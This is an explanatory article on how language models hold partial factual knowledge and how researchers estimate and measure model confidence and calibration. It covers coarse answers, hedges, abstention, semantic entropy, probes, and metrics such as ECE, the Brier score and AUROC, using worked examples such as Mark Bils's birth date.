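# Partial factual knowledge in language models: approximate answers, ranges and calibrated abstention

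## What it means for a model to know part of a fact

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. It answers factual questions from what it learned in training, and it learned only part of many facts. For *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 "When was Mark Bils born?" several times in December 2023. The answers included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. Bils, an economist at the University of Rochester, was born on 1 December 1958, so all three answers have the right year but the wrong day and month.

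A model has partial knowledge of a fact when it can reliably give a less detailed version of the fact but not the full detail. On this evidence, ChatGPT 3.5 had partial knowledge of Bils's date of birth. Granularity is how detailed an answer is. "1958" is coarser than "December 1958", which is coarser than "1 December 1958". If the full answer is true, each coarser version of it is also true.

Dates and places have natural levels of detail. For example, the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters in the Barbican Centre, which is in London, which is in the United Kingdom. For people, researchers have to choose the levels. Michael Madhusudan Dutta translated the play *Neel Darpan* into English, and "an Indian poet" is a coarser answer to the question of who translated it. Any other property of Dutta, such as his shoe size, would also be a coarser answer, so Yona and colleagues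 had to decide which properties make a useful one.

To say that a model "knows" something is to make a claim about its output. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as known if the model gives the right answer a probability above some threshold under every tested wording of the question. In symbols, P(a | q) > ε for each question q and its right answer a. The survey has a separate category for facts that a model gets right under some wordings but not others. The same threshold test can also describe partial knowledge, as when a model passes it for "1958" but fails it for "1 December 1958".

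A model can also get an answer right by guessing. Yona and colleagues raise this objection to their own approach, because coarse answers are easier to guess. Someone with a Russian-sounding name was quite likely born in Russia, but the name gives little help with the city. Similarly, a model that had stored only that Bils took a first degree in 1979 could subtract 21 and arrive at 1958 as the birth year. A reader who wants the year may not care how the model produced it, so long as the method usually works, but the method matters a good deal when measuring what the model has stored.

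### Why one question gets several answers

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. The software running the model randomly picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable piece, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. So the same question can get the answer "March" one time and "August" the next, even though the model hasn't changed.

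American dates put the month and day before the year, as in "March 22, 1958", so a model that starts in this format has to write a month and a day before it reaches the part it has right. Yona and colleagues conjecture, more generally, that models often reproduce the form such answers took in their training text at the expense of accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on the tests that developers use, most of which reward a lucky guess such as "September 30" and give no credit for admitting doubt. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but newer models still have this problem. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) addresses models that name a day or a city when their predictions support only a year or a country.

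Some arithmetic shows how a model can be nearly sure of a year and nearly certain to get the day wrong. The probability of a year is the sum of the probabilities of its days:

P(1958) = P(1 January 1958) + … + P(31 December 1958)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the year 1958 but has no information about the day. If that probability is spread evenly over the year, each day gets 0.9/365, or about 1 in 400. The probability of a broader answer is the sum of the probabilities of the specific answers it covers, so it is never less probable than any one of them. A model could therefore always give a safer answer by being less specific, all the way to "in the twentieth century", so it needs a rule for where to stop. DRAG, a method proposed by Yona and colleagues, samples several answers and gives the most detailed statement that they agree with.

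A model sometimes has no partial answer worth giving. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, as a day and month, and only if known. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The requested format did not allow "autumn" as an answer, but nothing in the three dates suggests that the model had even that information.

In other cases the answers vary within a narrow range. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right variant of the protein KRAS, G12C, on one attempt and the wrong one, G12D, on another. Both answers identify the target as a mutant form of KRAS. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* and call wrong answers of this sort confabulations. Such answers are arbitrary because which one appears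 depends on an irrelevant detail, such as the seed of the random number generator.

### Five replies to the same question

The three answers about Bils suggest that the model has good knowledge of the year and none of the day. A model in this state can reply in at least five ways.

A precise date, such as "22 March 1958", gives the reader the most information. It also implies confidence, since people seldom name a day unless they remember it or have looked it up. If only the year is right, the reader can't tell that from the reply, and anyone who discovers the error has reason to distrust the year as well.

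When a question asks for a date, "1958" can be a true answer even though it leaves 365 days open. People often answer like this. *Logic and Conversation*, by the philosopher Paul Grice (1975), lists maxims that speakers normally follow, including to be as informative as the conversation requires and to say nothing without adequate evidence. These two can conflict. A speaker who knows only roughly where a friend lives may therefore say "somewhere in the South of France", and the listener infers that the speaker knows no more than that. This inference is less reliable with a model, because it may answer "1958" either when it lacks the day or when it is just being brief. The year can also be wrong, or too coarse for the purpose, as when someone has to fill in a form that asks for the full date. An answer can even be too broad to be informative. For example, "Earth" is a correct birthplace for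 anyone, so a model can give that answer without knowing anything about the person.

"Between 1955 and 1960" is true for Bils but needlessly wide, since it covers six years. Ranges are more useful when a model can place a date only to within a few years, because they need not follow calendar divisions such as decades. For a birth in about 1959 or 1960, "the 1950s" is risky and "the twentieth century" is nearly useless, but "between 1957 and 1962" avoids both problems. A range can fail by missing the true value or, less visibly, by being so wide that it could hardly miss. Unless the model gives a probability, the reader also has to guess whether the range is meant to hold nine times in ten or only half the time. Ranges also work only for things that have an order, so a model can't use one to express uncertainty between two possible playwrights.

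"Probably 22 March 1958" contains a hedge, meaning words or a number that express doubt about an answer without changing its content. The reader learns that something is uncertain but, as Ellinger and Groh point out, not whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. For this model, "probably" is also false, since the chance of that particular day is about one in 400; "possibly" would be more accurate. Hedges can also get lost, since someone who copies the date into a table will most likely leave out "probably".

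A model that abstains by saying "I don't know" cannot mislead anyone about the date, and its reply is accurate about the day. But it withholds the year, which it could have given, and the reader may conclude that the model knows nothing about Bils. A model may also abstain on a question that it would have answered correctly.

Yona and colleagues hold that a coarse answer is better than a refusal whenever the model is confident of the coarse answer but not of the precise one. That seems right for most purposes. It is less clear for a reader who needs the exact day and would rather be told at once that the model doesn't know it. A reply such as "1958, but I don't know the day" tells that reader so and still gives other readers the year, with only a few extra words.

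### Memory, search and confident error

ChatGPT's answers about Bils are an example of a model answering from memory. Researchers call this the closed-book setting, in which the model's only source of facts is its parameters, the numbers set during training. An assistant with a search tool can instead take the date from a web page. Its errors can then have other causes too, such as an unreliable page or a page about the wrong person. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model still needs to be aware of its own limits when it can search. An assistant still needs a way to determine when to look a fact up, and how much weight to give a page that contradicts what the model has stored.

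The same paper distinguishes errors from confident errors. "Bils was born on 22 March 1958" and "My best guess is 22 March 1958" contain the same mistake, but only the first presents the date as reliable. Yona and colleagues would reserve "hallucination" for mistakes stated without suitable qualification. Kalai and colleagues apply it to plausible falsehoods in general, so hallucination counts from different papers may measure different things.

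Confident wording is also different from confidence in the technical sense, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how sure the model is of an answer. A simple way to get this number is sampling agreement, the share of a model's repeated answers to one question that match. ChatGPT's three quoted answers agreed completely on the year and not at all on the day, but their wording was equally definite about both. A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches the model's accuracy, so about 70 of 100 answers given at 70% confidence are right.

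### Ambiguous questions, missing records and firm errors

A model's answers can differ because the question is ambiguous. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of asking when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out. It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. A model that knew both dates exactly might give one date one time and the other the next. Its answers would look just like those in the case of Bils, with different days in the same month. "November 2001" would be true but would leave out information the model had. The better reply gives both dates and explains the difference.

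*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as ambiguous if two of its valid answers cannot both be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta is the capital of the American state. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not ambiguous, because the answers Rome, Italy and Europe all describe the same location at different levels of precision.

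The answers 22 March 1958 and 19 May 1958 contradict each other, as Tbilisi and Atlanta do. But Bils has only one birthday, so the conflicting dates are a sign of missing knowledge rather than a second meaning. Sampled answers cannot be used to distinguish these two kinds of contradiction without some check on which answers are valid.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty, in this setting, comes from an unclear question. They call for different replies. Yona and colleagues (2026) contrast "I do not recall X" with "It depends on what you meant by X".

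*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* distinguishes facts that one model lacks from facts that no human knows. Ellinger and Groh note that reference data may give only a year or a century of birth for people of antiquity. When only the year is recorded, a model that gives it has given all the available information. A model that gave a precise day would be making it up, and no reference work could refute it. It is more helpful for the model to say that no record of the day survives than to say "I don't know", which could leave the reader thinking that the answer can be looked up.

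*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of tests of whether models decline to answer when they should. It separates unknown answers from underspecified questions, outdated information and false premises. Giving a less specific answer doesn't help when the premise is false. If asked what year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, a model would be wrong to give even a decade, because he won only one.

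Agreement among answers is least useful as a guide when a model consistently repeats the same error. Suppose ChatGPT had answered "19 May 1957" every time. The complete agreement would have given no reason to try a coarser answer, and "May 1957" and "1957" would also have been wrong. Farquhar and colleagues trace some consistent errors to false material in the training data, such as common misconceptions. They distinguish these errors from confabulations because their method detects disagreement among answers, so it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

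Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, borrow a term from psychiatry for wrong answers with unusually high confidence. They count an error as a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeds the average confidence of its correct answers on the same set of questions. Whether an error counts therefore depends on the other questions in the set and on the method of estimating confidence. No threshold on that confidence score could remove the delusions without also removing many correct answers. Ellinger and Groh accordingly use agreement among sampled answers only to choose how detailed a reply to a question about dates or places should be, and they judge whether the reply is correct against outside reference data.

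## How a model's confidence in an answer is estimated

Developers can estimate a model's confidence from the agreement among its sampled answers, the probabilities it assigns to the words in an answer, its response when asked about that answer, or its internal activations. Some of these methods need almost no extra computation, while others require generating hundreds of extra answers or having full access to the model's parameters.

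### The probability of the answer's words

The cheapest signal is a by-product of writing the answer. Multiplying the probabilities of its pieces gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The probability a model assigns to an answer is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each piece, given the question and the pieces before it. Suppose a model writes "March 22, 1958" and assigns 0.3 to "March", 0.1 to "22" and 0.9 to "1958". The product is 0.027. Longer answers get lower products because they have more factors, so researchers often take the nth root, where n is the number of pieces. Here the cube root is 0.3. Neither number shows that nearly all the doubt concerns the month and day. The separate probabilities do show this, but the 0.9 is the probability of "1958" after the model has already written "March 22".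 To get the probability of the year alone, a developer would have to add up the probabilities of all the dates in that year or ask the model a separate question about the year.

A confidence score needs a threshold before it can be used to decide whether to answer. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) set the threshold using questions whose answers they knew. They chose the value that gave the fewest mistakes, counting both right answers withheld and wrong answers given.

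Word probabilities can understate a model's confidence because one fact can be worded in many ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The two answers share the available probability, so each can score low even when the model is confident about the person. Answers at different levels of detail, such as "1958" and "March 22, 1958", also compete for probability, although both can be true. Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem by offering lettered options, so that each answer was a single letter. In that format, the probabilities from their largest models matched the models' accuracy well. However, most real questions come without options, and some commercial services do not reveal word probabilities.

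### Agreement among ten sampled dates

Sampling agreement requires only the text of the answers. In an invented example, a model asked ten times for Mark Bils's date of birth answers 22 March 1958 three times, 19 May 1958 twice, and 15 August 1958, 3 June 1958, 11 October 1957, 7 April 1959 and 30 January 1961 once each. The table shows how much these answers agree at three levels of detail. Its last column gives a second measure, explained below.

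| Level of detail | Most common answer | Sampling agreement | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 22 March 1958 | 3 of 10 | 2.65 |
| Year | 1958 | 7 of 10 | 1.36 |
| Decade | 1950s | 9 of 10 | 0.47 |

The model's confidence is therefore 0.3 in the most specific answer, 0.7 in "1958" and 0.9 in "the 1950s". Ellinger and Groh require 16 of 20 samples to agree when they build training examples. With that 80% threshold, the answer here would be "the 1950s". A 70% threshold would give "1958", which is also true and narrows the range from a decade to a single year.

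Ten answers is a small sample for such a decision. If the model's long-run share of "1958" answers were 0.7, a batch of ten would contain five to nine of them about 92% of the time. Larger batches reduce this noise, but each extra sample takes as much computation as generating another answer.

Measuring agreement also requires a rule for what counts as the same answer. A short program can extract the year from a date, such as "1958" from "22 March 1958". Places are harder to compare because the program needs to know where they are, for example that "Lyon" and "Marseille" are both in France. Ellinger and Groh looked up such facts in Wikidata, a public database, and acknowledge that this can credit a model with knowledge it lacks.

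### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed to detect confabulations, deals with different wordings of one answer. They sample ten answers to a question and sort them into groups by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model or a specialised program checks. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all end up together. The last step measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

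H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c), the probability of group c, is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it. When a service doesn't provide these probabilities, p(c) can be estimated as the share of samples in group c. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version worked about as well. The table uses this version with base-2 logarithms, so the entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 3.32 bits if they all differ in meaning.

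Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over exact wordings. Semantic entropy requires generating ten answers to each question and comparing them with each other.

The grouping rule works poorly when answers differ in their level of detail. When a model was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some of its answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year, but the year does not imply the full date, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely confabulation. This hides the samples' agreement on the year, which is what matters most for a model with partial knowledge. Computing the entropy separately at each level of detail, as in the table,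 avoids the problem for dates, but not for answers without natural levels.

### Asking the model about its own answer

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage takes only a few extra words and can be done with any model. Feng and colleagues first had the model answer and then prompted it to "provide the probability that your guess is correct". When ChatGPT was tested on a set of exam questions, a threshold on these percentages almost never led it to abstain, so the method was little better than answering everything. Checking agreement among several attempts led to the right choice between answering and abstaining 74% of the time, compared with 69% for stated percentages.

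More recent open models do no better without special training. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten of them to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The estimates had almost no correlation with true accuracy (0.04). All ten models were small enough to run on one graphics processor and answered without writing out their reasoning, so the result may not hold for the largest models. Reasoning does not reliably solve the problem, however. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports mixed findings, including evidence that long reasoning can improve a model's answers while making it worse at judging them.

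Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of the word "True" as a confidence score, which they call P(True). This takes one short extra step but again requires access to probabilities. Models tended to rate their own answers too highly. Showing a model several of its other samples first improved its judgement, perhaps because alternatives such as "19 May" make "22 March" look less certain. The scores matched accuracy well when the prompt included worked examples and less well otherwise.

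P(True) can also be high for several incompatible answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model gave P(True) scores of 0.98 to both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", so the scores did not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. They were still an improvement on the word probabilities, which were 0.76 for "BMW" and close to zero for "Volvo Buses".

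### Ranking the right answer against distractors

A recognition test compares the right answer with plausible wrong ones (distractors). For part of their training data, Ellinger and Groh scored each correct answer and 20 distractors of the same kind and level of detail by average word probability. A level passes only if its correct answer scores higher than all 20 distractors, which would happen by chance about once in 21 tries. They keep the most detailed level that passes, provided every coarser level also passes. For Bils, the model might pick out "1958" from 20 other years but not "1 December 1958" from 20 other days.

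Gekhman and colleagues turn the same idea into a measure of knowledge. For each question they pair every right answer with every wrong one and compute

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The Volvo example has two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Word probability ranks three of the pairs correctly, so its K is 3/8. P(True) ranks five correctly, so its K is 5/8.

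Both versions need the right answer in advance, so they cannot supply a confidence score for a new question, though they can show what a model has stored or help to build training data. The result also depends on how plausible the distractors are, since almost any model can distinguish 1958 from 1658. A model may also select a right answer that it would never have generated unaided.

### A circuit for declining to answer

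Researchers can also look for signs of confidence in the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps determine whether the model answers. It consists of features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. "Can't answer" features are active by default and make the model more likely to respond that it has too little information. Familiar names activate "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.

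When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name turns off the model's default of declining to answer, and the model says "basketball". The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin leaves the default on, so the model declines. To test this account, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, and the model quite consistently said that Batkin plays chess. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

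The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the default refusal, so the model produced a plausible title. A similar failure may explain why a model gives a precise but wrong birthday for someone it has read about, although Anthropic did not test that case. The account describes a choice between answering and declining, with no separate control for how much detail to give.

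Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. Tracing one prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, so the method can be used to study confidence but not yet to compute it for each answer.

### Facts that models encode but do not say

Signals based on a model's output would miss any knowledge that never reaches the output. To look for such knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They trained it to separate right answers from wrong ones, then computed K on other facts using the probe's scores in place of word probabilities or P(True). They tested this on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to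 each question from each of three small open models.

The probe ranked answers better than any score based on the model's output. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in Gemma's 1,000 answers.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. Low agreement among a model's answers is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a fact, and its answers can largely agree on "BMW" even when its internal information favours Volvo.

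The probe does not make these facts easy to retrieve. Choosing the answer it ranked highest among 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer to the list by hand, which can't be done outside an experiment. It is also debatable whether ranking a supplied answer first amounts to knowing it. The researchers chose facts that are hard to guess, but a question about the "Volvo B58" contains a strong hint.

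### Do internal states track truth?

In an early study with fairly optimistic results, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from the question alone, how often their own answers would be right. The predictions worked well on the kinds of question used in training and partly carried over to other kinds, though the percentages became unreliable. To check whether the models had merely learned which questions are hard for everyone, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

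Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, offer newer evidence that models have usable self-knowledge. They put a trivia question to a model and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. A model that is usually right can look self-aware simply by always saying yes, so they used a measure from psychology that corrects for this:

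d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

When a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a question, d′ measures how well its yes or no separates the questions it answers correctly from those it gets wrong. The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that received a yes, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions that did. The function z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve, and d′ is the hit rate's position minus the false alarm rate's. A d′ of 0 means the yes or no carries no information about whether the answer is correct, and a d′ of 1 counts as moderate separation.

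Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. The published figures imply that Claude claimed to know the answers to about 84% of the questions it got right and 53% of those it got wrong. For Gemini, the shares were 97% and 88%. With these moderate scores, the models could partly distinguish the questions they could answer from those they couldn't, but they still claimed to know the answers to most of the questions they got wrong. Newer models have since replaced all three.

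Training improved the small models' judgement of what they knew. In each round, Park and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of a model and adjusted the model towards the copies that did best at both answering and judging what they knew. The d′ of Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 0.20 to 0.93. To test whether familiarity with the topic explained the gain, they taught the same model facts about invented events, then trained its self-judgement only on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

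*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. The paper gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in text. A model that follows this association will answer "Chicago" when asked where Obama studied, which the paper counts as correct. It may also answer "Chicago" when asked where he was born, which is wrong because he was born in Honolulu.

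Cheang and colleagues gave two small open models 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates, then blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer. They classed an error as associated with the name if the blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. They classed other errors as unassociated, meaning that the model had produced something generic.

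Probes detected the unassociated errors well. With Llama, they ranked a correct answer above such an error more than 90% of the time, but above an associated error only 58% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking by agreement among repeated samples was right 84% of the time for unassociated errors and 62% for associated ones, and ranking by word probability did no better than guessing on associated errors. About one in six of Llama's errors were associated. These errors were more common in answers about famous people, whom users probably ask about more often.

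These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most errors in the data of Cheang and colleagues came from missing knowledge, and a model that detects only those errors would still have a respectable d′. The results on invented facts can be explained the same way. After the teaching stage, the model answered about half of the questions correctly, presumably mostly those it had been taught, so it could judge its answers well by detecting whether it was recalling anything. Gekhman and colleagues do show internal information that favours the true answer over a more probable false one, but their probe compared answers to the same question, which is easier than judging one answer alone.

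Neither side tested partial knowledge. Cheang and colleagues checked each answer against the full fact, so a birth date with the right year and the wrong day would presumably count as an error. Some of the "associated" errors may therefore contain a correct year that the model recalled. Cheang and colleagues also did not test larger models or confidence stated as a percentage.

Results from Yax and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence follows its accuracy more closely when new questions resemble those it was trained on. After training, their models' confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on new topics. On arithmetic, where the new questions resembled the training questions, one model's confidence followed its accuracy almost perfectly. On unfamiliar medical topics, the same model's confidence followed the consistency of its answers more closely than their accuracy, and was often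 high on questions the model almost always got wrong.

### Why a repeated false association looks confident

Suppose a model has a strong association between Obama and Chicago and a weak one between Obama's birth and Honolulu. When asked for his birthplace, it assigns "Chicago" a high probability, so the word-based score is high. Nearly every sampled answer is then "Chicago", so agreement is high and semantic entropy is close to zero. The same association makes "Chicago" look plausible when the model judges whether the answer is true, and it can raise the percentage the model states as its confidence. A probe finds activity typical of recall because the model is recalling something. Of these methods, the ranking test alone would expose the error, and it could do so only because the tester supplies "Honolulu".

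These signals all depend on the same parameters, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and averaging them does not remove an error they share. The broader answer "the United States" would be true, but samples that agree on the city give no reason to use it.

Yona and colleagues (2026) accept this limit and propose a narrower meaning of confidence, in which "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again. A model can report this accurately without determining whether the answer is true.

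Detecting an error that a model repeats confidently requires information from outside the model. Feng and colleagues had other models review an answer, or argue for a different one to test whether the first model changed its answer. In 9 of 12 settings, at least one of these two methods beat every single-model method they tried. Review can help when the other models have learned the correct fact, but models trained on similar text may share the false association. The argument test also misses a wrong answer, such as "Chicago", if the model keeps it despite the opposing argument.

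## How calibration is measured, and what it does not show

To test whether a model's confidence is reliable, testers ask it questions with known answers, record its confidence in each answer and mark each one right or wrong. They summarise the results in a reliability diagram or in one of three numbers: expected calibration error, the Brier score or AUROC. The diagram and expected calibration error measure calibration, while AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

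### One set of answers, four measures

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 50 of its answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 50, of which 30 are right.

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and draws one point for each bin. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Here the 60% bin lies on the diagonal, while the 90% bin, with an accuracy of 70%, lies 20 percentage points below it.

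Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. The example gives 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so an ECE of 0.10 could also come from a model that is too cautious. A variant called RMS calibration error squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root of the average, so large gaps count for more. In the example it is 0.14.

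The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c in an answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The sum is 24.5. Dividing by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.245. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25.

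A model can't improve its expected Brier score by overstating or understating its confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of c, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when c = p. For this reason, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, included the Brier score in the reward they used to train a model to state its confidence.

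AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

Pairing each of the 65 right answers with each of the 35 wrong ones gives 2,275 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 700 of them, and 1,125 are ties. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (700 + 562.5) / 2,275, or about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The two answers in each pair are to different questions, whereas the measure K used by Gekhman and colleagues compares rival answers to the same question.

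The next table keeps the 100 answers as they are and changes only the confidence attached to them.

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |

Lowering the model's 90% confidences to 70% makes it perfectly calibrated, but AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers by confidence doesn't change. Stating 65% for every answer also brings the calibration error to zero and gives a better Brier score than the original confidences, although it doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

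All of this applies to single answers; numerical ranges need other measures, such as interval coverage and the Winkler score.

### How bins, graders and question sets change the result

Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the 60% group had 40 right answers instead of 30. With one bin for each group, confidence and accuracy differ by 20 points in each, and the ECE is 0.20. With a single bin for all the answers, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, and the ECE is zero.

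Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If each answer has its own bin, the accuracy in every bin is 0% or 100%, so a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all close to 60% would get an ECE of about 0.48. Wu and colleagues avoid choosing a bin width by using a smoothed calibration error, which replaces bins with weighted averages over nearby confidences.

The number of bins makes little difference when a model's confidences are nearly all alike. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's ECE on questions about tables was 0.234 with 10, 15 or 20 bins. GPT-4o's Brier score was also 0.234. The two scores match when a model's stated confidence is about 100% for every answer, because both then equal its share of wrong answers.

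Grading mistakes can also distort measured calibration. For *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and marked an answer right only if it matched an entry on a list of accepted wordings. They then reviewed 150 responses, using labels that ChatGPT proposed and one person checked, and found 40 right answers that the matching had marked wrong. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of case, so 40 in 150 is not an estimate of the overall rate. In the worked example, regrading just 5 of the 15 "wrong" answers in the 90% group as right would lower the ECE from 0.10 to 0.05.

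The grader also determines how much detail an answer must get right. If the model gives Mark Bils's birth date as 22 March 1958 with 90% confidence and only the year is correct, a grader that compares full dates marks the answer wrong, while one that compares years marks it right. A calibration figure therefore applies to only one level of detail, since the same model can be well calibrated about years and badly overconfident about days.

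The mix of questions can matter even more. If we add 100 easy questions to the worked example, and the model answers them all correctly at 99% confidence, the ECE falls to about 0.06 and AUROC rises from 0.55 to 0.82. Yet the model is no better at judging its original answers. A high AUROC may show only that the test included some questions that were very easy for the model.

A model can do better on one real question set by ECE and on another by AUROC. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports figures for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with a few worked examples in its prompt. The model was far better calibrated on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, with an ECE of 0.046 compared with 0.386 on TruthfulQA, which uses questions that invite common misconceptions. But it was far better at separating right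 answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.794 compared with 0.532 on TriviaQA.

### Calibration without discrimination

Yona and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that encouraging calibration results have hidden a lack of discrimination. Their example is a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a user can infer only that about 40% of its answers are wrong and can't use the stated confidence to identify them.

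A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even when its confidence does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* reports that one baseline method, applied to Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, had an ECE of only 0.013 but an AUROC of 0.495, slightly worse than guessing. Its Brier score was 0.249, almost the same as the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% confidence to every answer.

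Two models can also have nearly the same calibration error but very different discrimination. On the questions about tables, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had ECEs of 0.234 and 0.235, but AUROCs of 0.522 and 0.812. GPT-4o's stated confidence would therefore give a developer almost no help in filtering out wrong answers, while Gemini's would help a good deal.

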